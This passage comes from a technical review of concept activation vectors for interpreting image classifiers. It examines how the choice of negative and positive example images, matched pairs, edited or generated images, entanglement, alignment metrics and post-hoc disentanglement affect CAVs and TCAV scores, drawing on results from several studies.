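| Noise | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0.8, 1) | 0.615 | How do photographs of striped things differ from static? |
| The same images without their stripes | (0, 0, 0.8, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | What changes when only the stripes change? |

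### Random images, labelled absences and noise

Random images are the usual choice because they are easy to get, which is why Wenkmann and Garreau use them. The table shows that random images leave most of the grass signal in the CAV.

Some random images will also show the concept. If they resemble the positive set, they shorten the mean difference without changing its direction, as mislabelled positives do. They also lower the accuracy of the linear classifier. If 30% of the random images have stripes, a perfect stripe detector matches the labels on only 70% of the negative set, or 85% of all images when the two sets are equally large. Accuracy against random negatives can therefore be mediocre because the concept is common among them, even when the network encodes it.

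Images labelled as lacking the concept avoid this problem, but they require a dataset that records which images lack it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used Broden, a collection of images with outlines around the labelled objects. For each concept, such as building, dog or car, they trained on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. Because both sets come from one collection, they differ less in source and style, but they can still differ in what tends to appear alongside the object. Pictures without buildings probably also show fewer streets, so a CAV for "building" may partly represent streets.

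Schnoor and colleagues contrasted blue images with random noise, using a ResNet18 and the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Noise was good enough for testing their predictions of how activations spread along a CAV. It would be a poor way to explain how the network represents blue, because the classifier can separate the images from the noise using anything that photographs have and noise lacks. Schnoor and colleagues also showed that people can deliberately manipulate explanations by choosing which negatives to use.

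### Rival concepts

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. Kim and colleagues proposed relative CAVs to distinguish such concepts more finely. The user collects images of two concepts, C and D, and trains the linear classifier to separate them. An activation's position along the resulting vector indicates whether the image is closer to C or to D. With three or more concepts, the negative set for each combines the images of all the others, so stripes, for example, would be trained against dots and mesh.

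When each set of images shows a different concept, swapping the sets reverses the vector, so a TCAV score of 0.8 for "striped rather than dotted" becomes 0.2 for "dotted rather than striped" (as long as no sensitivity is exactly zero). The score therefore can't show how either concept affects the class on its own. For example, if stripes have no effect on the model's output for a class but dots always lower it, the relative TCAV score for stripes is 1.

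Features that both concepts share also cancel. Kim and colleagues' experiments on the class "suit" included bolo ties, Windsor ties and bow ties. A contrast between kinds of tie can show which kind the network associates most with suits, but not whether ties matter to the classification at all.

This cancellation is useful when the shared features are a nuisance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which examines traits that one model passes on to another in training, computes the direction for an animal from 60 photographs of that animal and 60 of ten other animals. Both sets are photographs of animals, so the direction should not stand for "photograph" or "animal" in general. The researchers then measured how far unrelated images had shifted along the direction. These images included the 60 photographs of other animals, which could have biased the result. The shift was 5.44%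 for the full set and 4.97% for only the scenes and synthetic clouds, so the overlap made little difference.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts each concept with all the others on a list, which has 3,602 entries for ImageNet. A language model proposes attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model outlines them in the images. The CAV for an attribute is the mean difference between 100 outlined segments that show it and 100 that show other attributes.

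Using segments keeps most of the background out of both sets. But if the software fills the rest of the frame with black or a flat colour, the network also responds to the artificial edge, which is a new confound. To avoid this, Elisha and colleagues carry the segment's outline through the layers of a convolutional network and keep only the activations that come from pixels inside it. Their CAVs produced more faithful explanation maps than CAVs built in four other ways. The methods differed in several respects, including how the network processed the segments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives.

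### The skin-lesion experiment

Nicolson and colleagues compared random negatives with "absent" negatives. They trained a ResNet50 on the skin-lesion photographs of ISIC 2019 to distinguish melanoma from other lesions, and it reached an AUC of 0.91 on validation images. The concepts came from derm7pt, a dataset in which experts labelled 12 clinical concepts. Several of these are opposites; for example, vascular structures can be regular, irregular or absent.

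The researchers also labelled three possible confounds by hand: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. They used 70 images per concept and drew 30 sets of random negatives, which gave 30 CAVs for each concept.

With random negatives, the linear classifiers for the clinical concepts were 50% to 65% accurate, where 50% is chance. The random images were presumably also pictures of lesions, so some would have shown the concept. With "absent" negatives, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, still well below the 80% to 90% for the hand-labelled confounds. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy for the confounds to the simplicity of those features.

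The "absent" negatives gave higher accuracy, but the similarities between the CAVs suggested that they were not the better choice. One would expect the CAVs for regular and irregular vascular structures to point in opposite directions, or at least to be less similar to each other than to those for unrelated concepts. With "absent" negatives, however, opposed concepts were often the most similar pairs. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

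The problem was not visible in the TCAV scores, which looked much the same with either kind of negative set and, for many concepts, agreed across layers. Atypical and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. A user who looked only at these scores could easily have concluded that the network diagnoses melanoma much as a doctor does. Nicolson and colleagues judged neither set of scores meaningful, because the CAVs from random negatives barely detected their concepts and those from "absent" negatives did not seem to represent the concepts they were named after.

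### Why a shared negative set can make opposites similar

Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the opposed concepts became similar because they shared a negative set. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the average activations of the three groups of images form an equilateral triangle, so that every group is equally far from the other two:

- absent: (0, 0)
- regular: (1, 0)
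- irregular: (0.5, 0.866)

If the absent images are the negative set, the mean-difference CAVs for "regular" and "irregular" are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

Now suppose the negatives are random images, with the three groups equally common among them. The negative average is then the centre of the triangle, (0.5, 0.289). The CAVs become (0.5, −0.289) and (0, 0.577), and their cosine similarity is −0.5. The two concepts now look opposed, although the network and the positive images have not changed.

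More generally, let $s$ be the share of absent images in the negative set, with the rest split equally between regular and irregular. Then

$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{3s^2 - 1}{3s^2 + 1}$$

The similarity is 0.32 when $s = 0.8$, for example. When $s = 0$, the negative set is half regular and half irregular, so the CAV for "regular" has the same direction as the relative CAV of regular against irregular. The similarity is then −1.

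This illustrates the hypothesis but does not prove it. Nicolson and colleagues used classifier CAVs, not mean differences, and real group averages need not form an equilateral triangle. They also observed a similarity of 0.11, which is much lower than 0.5.

Another, more innocent explanation is that both CAVs may include the presence of visible vessels, since regular and irregular vascular structures both show vessels and the absent images used as negatives do not. The CAVs would then capture a real difference between the concept images and the negatives, but not the difference the user had in mind. One could test this by giving two unrelated concepts, such as regular streaks and regular vascular structures, the same negative set. If their CAVs also became more similar, the shared set would be the likely cause. A user who wants to know about regularity can directly contrast regular vascular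 structures with irregular ones.

The same geometry may partly explain why the CAVs for red, green and blue had negative cosine similarities with one another in Nicolson and colleagues' artificial images of coloured shapes. The researchers attribute the negative similarities to the network having learned that an object can have only one colour, and conclude that the red CAV also means "not blue" and "not green".

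Random negatives contain blue and green objects, and subtracting them pushes the red CAV away from those colours whatever the network has learned. For example, a layer might count the red, green and blue objects in an image on three perpendicular axes. If the colours are equally common and every image has the same number of objects, the mean-difference CAVs for any two colours have a cosine similarity of −0.5.

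The effect shrinks as the list of concepts grows. If the negatives for each of $K$ equally common concepts are images of all the other concepts, the average similarity between CAVs of equal length is $-1/(K-1)$. This average is −0.5 for three concepts but only about −0.003 for 348, the number Elisha and colleagues found in a dataset of birds.

### Pairs near the boundary

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, proposes to ignore most of both sets and use only the examples nearest to the border between two concepts, C and D. The method has four steps:

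1. For every activation in each set, find the nearest activation in the other set.
2. Keep the pairs in which each member is the nearest neighbour of some activation in the other set.
3. Subtract the D member of each pair from the C member, and scale the difference to length 1.
4. Find the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to these differences.

The resulting vector describes how borderline examples of D differ from the examples of C that they most resemble. The method can find matched negatives on its own, but only if the negative set contains them. For a zebra on grass, the nearest negative is then likely to be an unstriped animal on grass, so the grass contributes little to the vector.

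Walker tested the method on a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept, and compared it with relative CAVs from a linear classifier. A step along the boundary vector almost always raised the target digit's score and lowered the original digit's score more than a step along the CAV did. The boundary vector also required a smaller change to the activation to make the network read a 0 as a 2. This was true even of zeros far from the boundary, so the vector had not merely fitted the few examples used to compute it.

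Boundary vectors were also better at addition. The vector from 3 to 2 plus the vector from 2 to 1 should resemble the vector from 3 to 1, and this kind of sum worked out more often for boundary vectors than for CAVs. But unscaled mean-difference CAVs pass this test by construction:

$$(\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_2) + (\bar{a}_2 - \bar{a}_3) = \bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_3$$

Walker compared boundary vectors only with classifier CAVs, so the gain may come from using any differences between activations rather than from choosing pairs near the border.

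The other two results measure how efficiently a vector changes a class score, not how well it represents a concept. Directions that fool a network can also change its scores with very small steps. In addition, the concepts here were the network's own classes. A concept such as "striped" usually isn't a class, so it has no target score to raise.

The method is also slower, because the time to find the pairs grows with the square of the number of images. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, it found fewer pairs in later layers, so the vector depended on fewer images. Walker interprets this drop as information about the shape of the border and reports that the vectors still captured the relationship between the classes.

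### Matched pairs

The cleanest contrast is between two images that differ only in the concept. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) shows why in a different setting, by testing whether vision-language models can learn a concept from one positive and a few negative examples. Suppose the positive example is a camel with a certain texture and pattern, and the concept is the camel's shape. A rabbit with the same texture and pattern rules out both features at once. A rabbit that shares only the texture leaves the pattern as a possible answer, so the model has to combine several negatives. With only the positive example or only the negatives, the models scored at most 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5.

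Real photographs rarely come in such pairs. Sonthalia and colleagues point out that even a handwritten 2 and 3 differ in style and stroke width. They therefore matched twos with threes one-to-one so that the total distance between paired activations was as small as possible, assuming that images with nearby activations are otherwise alike.

This helps when the object is to study individual differences, as in their work. It does nothing for a mean-difference CAV as long as every image gets a partner, because the average of the paired differences is always the difference of the averages:

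$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i^+ - a_i^-) = \bar{a}_+ - \bar{a}_-$$

If the 3s have thicker strokes on average, thickness enters the CAV however the images are paired. To remove it, the user has to discard images that lack a good partner or create the missing partners. Pahde and colleagues created partners by inserting timestamps into photographs, but most concepts are harder to add with software.

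Image-editing models have widened the choice of comparison images. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used them to find directions in models that generate both text and images, rather than in classifiers. They chose eight concepts, each with two opposite poles, such as happy and sad or clean and dirty. For each concept, they generated 100 neutral images and used an editing model to make two versions of each, one closer to each pole, while keeping the subject, pose, framing and background the same. The direction is the average difference between the two versions.

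Editing images in both directions is better than comparing edited images with the originals, because both sets have passed through the editor and any trace it leaves on every picture cancels out. But a side effect of only one of the edits remains. For example, if the editor brightens the light whenever it makes someone happier, brightness becomes part of the direction for "happy".

Zeng and colleagues inspected every pair by hand and redid the failed edits (fewer than 5%). Edits of size, depth and left-right position were less reliable, so they used other editing models for those. They then added each direction to the activations during image generation and used a judge model to check whether the picture had changed as intended. Averaged over different strengths, the success rate was 83% for one generator (UniAR) but only 44% and 43% for the other two (Emu3.5 and Liquid).

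This success shows that the directions contain the concept, but they may also contain other information. Matching the examples also cannot remove associations that the network has learned. For example, Zeng and colleagues computed a direction from English sentences and their French translations, and in generated pictures it also made people look more feminine.

### Confounds from editing and generation

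The evidence on whether edits introduce confounds is indirect. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-Image-1 to remove a concept from photographs while changing as little else as possible. For pictures of golf balls, the concepts to remove included grass, plastic and roundness. They used the edited pictures to test explanations, not to compute CAVs.

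To check the edits, they measured how much each one lowered the concept's importance score and the classifier's probability for the class. The two drops had a rank correlation of 0.656, which they took as support for the removal process. But an edit could also lower both numbers by damaging the picture in some other way. Removing a golf ball's roundness, for example, would probably change the rest of the ball too.

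A more direct check would be to use the editor to make a change unrelated to the concept, then compute a direction from the edited and original pictures. If that direction resembled the concept's CAV, the CAV would partly represent the editor's effect on the pictures.

Generating example images from a text prompt is easier than editing pairs, but it gives less control over what else appears in the picture. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) generated 200 images for each of six concepts, including "pews" and "brass", by prompting Stable Diffusion with only the concept's name. The results still needed checking by hand to remove errors and artefacts.

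Astolfi and colleagues tested how well generated images can replace real ones as the positive set. They used 41 concepts, three image generators and four classifiers, with the same negatives for real and generated images. The average cosine similarity between the CAV built from real images and the one built from generated images was 0.54 for both Flux 1.1 and GPT-Image-1, and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, or angles of 54 to 57 degrees. The similarity varied greatly between concepts and generators. For "cloister", it was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion and 0.39 with GPT-Image-1. For "cast iron", it was no higher than 0.31 with any generator.

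The generated sets were also less diverse. When the researchers computed two CAVs from separate samples of the same set, the CAVs were more alike for generated images than for real ones at every sample size. Close agreement between repeated runs therefore doesn't show that generated images represent a concept well, because the generator may just be producing similar pictures.

The effect on importance scores was smaller. Scores from generated and real images differed by about 0.04 on average, although their distributions were clearly distinct. Removing a concept from the test pictures lowered its score by an average of 0.031 with CAVs built from real images and by 0.013 to 0.016 with CAVs built from generated ones, so the latter were about half as responsive to whatever the edits changed.

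If the positives are generated images and the negatives are real photographs, the CAV can partly represent the look of generated images. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* avoids this confound in its directions by using generated images of other concepts as the negatives.

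## Features that accompany the concept in the positive images

Photographs of neckties usually show men, and photographs of horses often show grass. Unless the negative images show men or grass as often, the CAV for "necktie" may also respond to beards, and the CAV for "horse" to pasture. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. By their strict definition, a necktie CAV is entangled with beards if every bearded face scores higher along it than every beardless face, but in practice they compare the two distributions of scores.

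### Two causes of entanglement

Entanglement can come from the example images or from the network. Suppose again that each activation is a sum of features with fixed directions, and that the mean-difference CAV for stripes is $v = d_s u_s + d_g u_g$, where $s$ stands for stripes and $g$ for grass. If both directions have length 1, adding one unit of grass to an image changes its score along the CAV by

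$$v \cdot u_g = d_g + d_s \,(u_s \cdot u_g)$$

The term $d_g$ is the surplus of grass in the positive set, which the user can reduce to zero by choosing other images. The term $u_s \cdot u_g$ is the cosine similarity between the network's own directions for stripes and grass, which stays the same whatever images the user collects.

Let $d_s$ be 1. If the network's directions for stripes and grass are perpendicular and the positive set has a grass surplus of 0.6, the CAV's response to grass is 0.6. It is also 0.6 if the images are perfectly matched but the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. In the second case, the CAV is exactly the direction in which the network represents stripes, so better photographs can't improve it.

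To find out which cause is at work, a user can rebuild the CAV from images in which stripes and grass occur independently. Any entanglement that remains in a mean-difference CAV then comes from the network. (In a classifier CAV, correlations within each set can tilt the direction as well.)

### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues used Elements, their generator of synthetic pictures, to study associations in the training data. Each picture contains four objects. In the simple version, each object is a square, circle, triangle or plus sign in red, green or blue, with a solid, striped or spotted texture. They trained a small convolutional network on each of three training sets, then computed 30 CAVs per concept with different random negatives.

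| Training set | Rule | Average similarity between the CAVs for red and triangle |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | All combinations are equally likely | No positive association |
| E2 | Only triangles can be red | Slightly positive |
| E3 | All red objects are triangles, and all triangles are red | Nearly as high as between two CAVs for red |

The scores of individual pictures followed the same trend. In E1, red pictures scored about the same as random ones along the CAV for triangles. In E2 and E3, pictures of red objects and pictures of triangles both scored above random pictures along either CAV.

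The misleadingly high TCAV score of red for the class "striped triangles", described earlier, came from E2. In E1, only the CAVs for stripes and triangles scored high for that class across several layers.

Nicolson and colleagues attribute the rising similarity to the association that the networks learned, but their positive images changed along with the training sets. Each positive image for red contains four red objects whose other properties vary only as far as the training set allows. In E2, every object in the positive set for red is therefore a triangle, while only a third of the objects in the random negatives are triangles if the permitted pairs of colour and shape are equally common. Because of this difference, even a network that had learned no association could give a red CAV that responds to triangles.

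In E3, the positive sets for red and triangle both consist of pictures of four red triangles, so the two CAVs have to be nearly identical, whatever the network has learned. The experiments show that an association between concepts can produce a misleading TCAV score, but they don't show how much of the effect comes from the network and how much from the probe images.

Exchanging the probe datasets would help to separate the influence of the images from that of the network. If the E2 positives also made the red and triangle CAVs similar in the E1 network, the images alone could explain the similarity. Testing the E2 network on red squares and circles would show more directly how it represents red, although a network that has never seen a red square may produce unusual activations for one.

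With real photographs, the two causes usually occur together. For example, horses tend to appear in pastures in both the user's pictures and the network's training pictures.

### Changing the images but not the network

Experiments on position show the effect of the example images more clearly, because the network stays the same. Nicolson and colleagues made positive sets in which the concept appeared only on the left or only on the right. They couldn't rearrange the contents of ImageNet photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges.

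Folding a flattened concept activation vector (CAV) back into the layer's grid and computing the length of the part at each position shows where the CAV has its weight. With ordinary positive images, the average map of these lengths was even. When the positive images showed the concept only on the left, most of the weight was on the left, and images with stripes on the left scored higher along the CAV than images with stripes on the right.

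These position-specific CAVs gave different TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left scored high, while those for the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. The difference is useful here because it correctly shows that the network's response depends on position. But position is a confound for a user who wants a CAV for stripes in general. Randomly flipping the probe images can reduce this confound, and doing so in the skin-lesion experiment made the linear classifiers for rulers, dark corners and dark borders more accurate.

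Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested whether concept methods assign importance to a feature the network cannot have learned to use. They trained a VGG16 on skin-lesion photographs, then inserted an image of a microscope lens into some of the melanoma pictures they used to audit the network. Because the network had never seen this artefact in training, the artefact's importance should have been near zero, however strongly it correlated with melanoma in the audit images.

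Rane and colleagues compared the artefact with 17 other concepts and classes. As its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, its share of the total importance, measured by a linear classifier's accuracy, rose to as much as 12%. An equal split would give each of the 18 a share of 5.6%. The scores from two kinds of CAV were also high, but they fluctuated instead of rising steadily with the correlation.

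The researchers repeated the test with a timestamp, which no training set contained. Its share stayed around 9% with mean-difference CAVs but varied between 0.5% and 11% with classifier CAVs. The audit images can therefore make an irrelevant feature seem important even when it is absent from the training data, although correlation alone doesn't explain why the CAV scores varied so much.

For artefacts like these, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the examples for a confound's CAV from one class. If timestamps are more common on melanomas, the user compares melanomas with and without a timestamp, so that the features of melanoma cancel out. Pfau and colleagues instead use the same number of images per class for each concept. Both methods need images that break the association, and E3 has none because all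 its red objects are triangles.

### Classifiers trained without the concept

In ordinary photographs, it is hard to know how much of a CAV comes from accompanying features. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues investigated this by training classifiers on the accompanying features without the concept. They used activations from a late layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. From Broden, they took the 148 objects that appear in at least 150 images and cover at least 1% of the image area. For an object such as a horse, the procedure is as follows:

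1. Train an ordinary linear classifier on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Apply it to further images without horses, and collect 50 that it mistakes for horse images.
3. Train a second classifier that uses these 50 false positives as its positive set and the original 50 images without horses as its negative set.
4. Test both classifiers on the same 100 new images with horses and 100 without.

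The classifiers trained without any examples of the concept averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones.

The two CAVs for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the CAVs for sink and toilet had a similarity of 0.44, and those for countertop and toilet, the most similar pair of different concepts in the paper's list, had a similarity of 0.54. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the predictive power of ordinary CAVs comes from spurious correlations.

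The accuracy result is stronger evidence than the cosine similarity. Both classifiers use the same negative images, which can make two CAVs similar even when their positives have little in common. In the equilateral triangle of group averages described earlier, a shared negative set alone produces a similarity of 0.5. Selecting false positives raises the similarity further, because the researchers choose images that score high along the ordinary CAV. A classifier trained to separate randomly chosen images without horses from the same negative set would be a better baseline than sink and toilet.

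The false positives for "car" suggested an association with roads and buildings, but those for "dog" suggested one with features of living animals. Fur and legs are part of what a dog looks like, though they aren't enough to make something a dog. Some of the 74% may therefore come from parts of the concept itself that other objects share, rather than from scenery.

An imperfect CAV can still give sensible TCAV scores. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues applied CAVs for "dog" to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With every kind of CAV they tried, a step towards "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time and the scores of most other classes close to 50% of the time.

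### Measuring concept alignment

Since accuracy can't show whether a CAV represents its concept, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three families of metric for concept alignment.

**Hard accuracy** measures how well the linear classifier sorts images after researchers replace their backgrounds with random pictures that lack the concept. A classifier that relies on pasture to recognise horses should fail when the horse appears against another background. The cut-out images can look unnatural, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the editing.

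**The segmentation score** measures how much of the evidence for the concept comes from the object. At each position in the layer's grid, the researchers multiply the activation by the CAV, sum over the channels and add a share of the classifier's offset. The score is the fraction of the positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline.

**Augmentation robustness** measures how little the score along the CAV changes when the researchers flip an image, remove its colour, add noise or replace its background. If $\Delta a_i$ is the resulting change in the activation of image $i$, and $v$ has length 1, the robustness over $n$ images is

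$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|v \cdot \Delta a_i|}{\lVert \Delta a_i \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the changes are perpendicular to the CAV. A random direction would also score about 0.997 in a layer with 100,352 dimensions, so high robustness means little unless the CAV also detects the concept.

The researchers compared classifier and mean-difference CAVs with a segmentation CAV, trained to predict the object's outline from the contributions at each position. They also tested a mixed CAV, the average of a classifier CAV and a segmentation CAV. In the pooled version of each method, they gave each channel a single weight across all positions, so that the CAV can't weight one part of the picture more than another. The table shows averages over five repeats.

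| CAV | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Mean difference, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
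| Segmentation, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

The pooled segmentation CAV had the best hard accuracy and was the most robust to all four changes. The ordinary segmentation CAV had the best segmentation score, as expected, because its training optimises much the same thing. On unaltered images, the pooled classifier and pooled mixed CAVs were the most accurate. A fifth method trained one CAV on both tasks at once, but it was hard to optimise and mostly did worse than averaging two CAVs.

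The best hard accuracy, 0.607, is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Of the four methods in the table, the mean difference had the lowest hard accuracy and segmentation score, with or without pooling. This is consistent with its formula, which includes every feature that is more common in one set than in the other. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that including all these features could help in removing biases, where the aim may be to find everything that accompanies the concept.

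Pooling improved hard accuracy and reduced a positional confound. The ordinary CAV for "building" often had weight in the upper corners of the image, probably because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Pooled CAVs relied on the corners much less, but the effect did not disappear entirely. The researchers suspect that padding around the edge of an image lets the network encode position in its channels.

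### Swatches, scenes, crops and outlines

The way users make the positive images determines which features accompany the concept. For their ImageNet experiments, Pfau and colleagues used texture images from Broden and patches of colour with added noise, which contain little scenery. A patch of red has no fire engine or street, but it also lacks the objects and depth of an ordinary photograph. If the negatives are random photographs, the CAV may partly represent a flat surface that fills the frame. Pfau and colleagues contrast each colour or texture with the others, which should cancel much of this difference.

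They note that a user could instead define red with photographs of red objects, or with the 100 reddest images in the validation set. They recommend choosing the set for which meaningless CAVs give the least variable scores. This makes real effects easier to detect, but it doesn't test whether red objects in the set share some other feature.

Positive images that show whole scenes contain the most context. In Nicolson and colleagues' experiments with ImageNet, the CAVs most similar to the one for "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the hedges in the positive set stood next to a path or road.

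Cropping removes part of the scene, but a crop can still contain background. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) offers indirect evidence of this from a method that finds concept directions in image patches without labelled positive and negative sets. The paper reports the best results with patches of around 50 pixels and at least ten concepts. Patches of that size contained enough background, such as the sea behind waterbirds, for the background to form its own direction. This helps when searching for a bias, but it also suggests that small crops of a bird can still include a lot of sea.

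Outlines remove more of the background, but the activations inside them may not represent the concept clearly. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) found that many tokens, the small pieces into which a transformer divides its input, scored no differently inside the labelled region than outside it. Only a small group with very high scores stood out. Segmentation can also lead a CAV to represent the wrong part of the concept. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' experiments, segmentation CAVs for "car" mainly represented shiny metal, while classifier CAVs represented wheels and roads. Shiny metal covers more of a car, but wheels may better distinguish it from other metal objects, such as refrigerators.

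Changing only the texture of an object gives the best control. Pfau and colleagues replaced the surfaces of clothes in small pictures with patterns such as spirals and zigzags, so the same shirt could appear with either. If the concept were a single direction, switching patterns would move every shirt's activation the same way. They measured how closely one direction could reproduce all the changes, with 100% being a perfect match. Across four layers, the figure was only 24% to 44% for texture, compared with 37% to 84% for contrast in medical slides. Well-matched images remove accompanying features, but a single direction still can't capture a concept that the network represents differently in different pictures.

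### Separating concepts after the fact

When better images are unavailable, users can try to correct the CAVs themselves. The simplest correction subtracts an unwanted direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took the CAV $f$ trained on false positives and removed its component from the ordinary CAV $v$, both scaled to length 1:

$$v_{\text{cured}} = v - (v \cdot f)f$$

The researchers then generated synthetic images that scored as high as possible along each CAV. For "car", the vegetation and road were much less prominent after the subtraction. This looks promising, but synthetic images are hard to interpret, and the subtraction also removes any genuine car features that the false positives contain. They point out that the method assumes subtraction works better than retraining with the false positives as negatives.

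Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust many CAVs together. They start from mean-difference CAVs and minimise

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha L_{\text{orth}}$$

The first term keeps the CAVs close to the activations of their examples. The second adds up the squared cosine similarities between different CAVs, so it is lowest when all are perpendicular. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to separation, and users can also increase the penalty for chosen pairs.

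The researchers tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces labeled for 40 attributes, and on cartoon birds whose beaks and tails they had deliberately correlated. In both VGG16 and ResNet18, the CAVs became almost perfectly perpendicular after 300 rounds of training. The average AUC often rose at first, then settled slightly below its starting value.

The change in AUC varied between concepts. For CelebA and VGG16, "pale skin" gained the most, "young" lost the most and "black hair" hardly changed. When the researchers trained CAVs from scratch with different penalties, values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 gave perpendicular directions and good AUCs. With much larger values, the AUC collapsed because the penalty outweighed the evidence from the examples.

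AUC is a doubtful measure of how much cleaning harms a CAV, though. If most people with neckties in CelebA are men, a necktie CAV that also responds to beards can sort CelebA images better than one that responds only to neckties. AUC may therefore fall because the CAV has lost a shortcut, and a stable AUC doesn't prove that the CAV still points in the right direction.

Applications give more direct evidence. Erogullari and colleagues added the CAV for "wearing necktie" to the activations of an image generator trained on faces. The original CAV added moustaches and glasses along with the necktie. The separated CAV also added the necktie but changed the face much less. These were examples for visual inspection, not a count over many images.

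One experiment measured the effect on shortcut removal with a VGG16 that recognises blond hair. A timestamp was added to 40% of the blond pictures and 0.5% of the others, so the network learned to rely on it. Half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without also had a white box added. Removing the original timestamp CAV from the activations improved accuracy on stamped test images only slightly and sharply reduced it on clean ones. Removing the timestamp CAV that had been separated from the white box gave good accuracy on both.

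Removing the original CAV probably did so much damage because timestamps occurred mostly on pictures of blond people, so removing it also removed information about blond hair. Building the CAV by comparing blond people with and without a timestamp might have solved much of this problem without changing the CAV afterwards, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

Whether perpendicular CAVs are more accurate depends on the cause of the entanglement. Löwdin orthogonalisation, which makes a set of vectors perpendicular while changing them as little as possible overall, shows why. If the columns of $V$ are the original CAVs, the new ones are

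$$V^* = V(V^\top V)^{-1/2}$$

Suppose the network's directions for stripes and grass are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but confounded images give CAVs of (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Once we scale these CAVs to length 1, the formula recovers (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly, because the two confounds are equally strong.

Suppose that the images are perfectly matched and the network's directions are (1, 0) for stripes and (0.6, 0.8) for grass. Both CAVs are already correct, but the formula turns each by 18 degrees. The new CAV for stripes is (0.95, −0.32). A step along it adds stripes and removes a third as much grass, so the correction introduces an error. The formula uses only the CAVs, which are not enough to determine where their similarity came from.

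Theory gives a reason to expect perpendicular concept directions in some networks. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) considers models that correctly recognise new combinations of familiar concepts. In its proof for concepts with two values, changing one concept must leave the linear prediction of every other concept unchanged, which makes their directions perpendicular. This result applies to networks that generalise well, but training on E3 never requires a network to distinguish red from triangular, so there is little reason to assume that it represents them separately.

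Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also argue that, in practice, a penalty on similarity does little to identify the right directions unless the user trains many CAVs together, because a high-dimensional space has so many nearly perpendicular directions. Erogullari and colleagues used all 40 CelebA attributes, but a user with only two or three labelled concepts would have much weaker constraints.

Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the labelled concepts and the classes together, instead of building a separate CAV for each concept. When several concepts could explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the strongest contributor. It also reports how much variation the concepts and classes leave unexplained.

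In the skin-lesion tests, ICON gave less than 1% of the importance to artefacts that the networks had never seen. When the researchers trained ten networks with the microscope artefact on 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures, the artefact's importance at the output rose from about zero to 43%. In simulated pictures, raising the correlation between relevant and irrelevant concepts from 0 to 0.6 multiplied the false importance by 8 to 12 for linear classifiers, but by at most 1.2 for ICON.

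Despite this accuracy, ICON has drawbacks. It needs labels for the correlated concepts, and it gives percentages instead of directions that a user could add to or remove from an activation. It could also hide a weaker concept that the network uses, because it assigns shared variation to the strongest one.

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, argue that any vector built from two sets of examples is unstable, because changing either set changes the measured importance while the network's output stays the same. Their own method covers the part of the picture that shows the concept and measures how far the class probability falls. They compared TCAV with importance scores obtained by covering concepts outlined by people or software. Across three networks, the rank correlation was 0.19 to 0.32 for CelebA and 0.03 to 0.12 for COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. Their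 method agreed better with these scores, but it also works by covering regions, so this benchmark favours it.

Tokas and colleagues still need directions to find the concept. They derive these from words and separate them with Löwdin orthogonalisation, but warn that this step can add noise with some vision-language models. Covering a region separates concepts only if they occupy different places, so covering the mouth to measure the effect of a smile also covers any lipstick.

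## Variation with the sample drawn, its size and the layer

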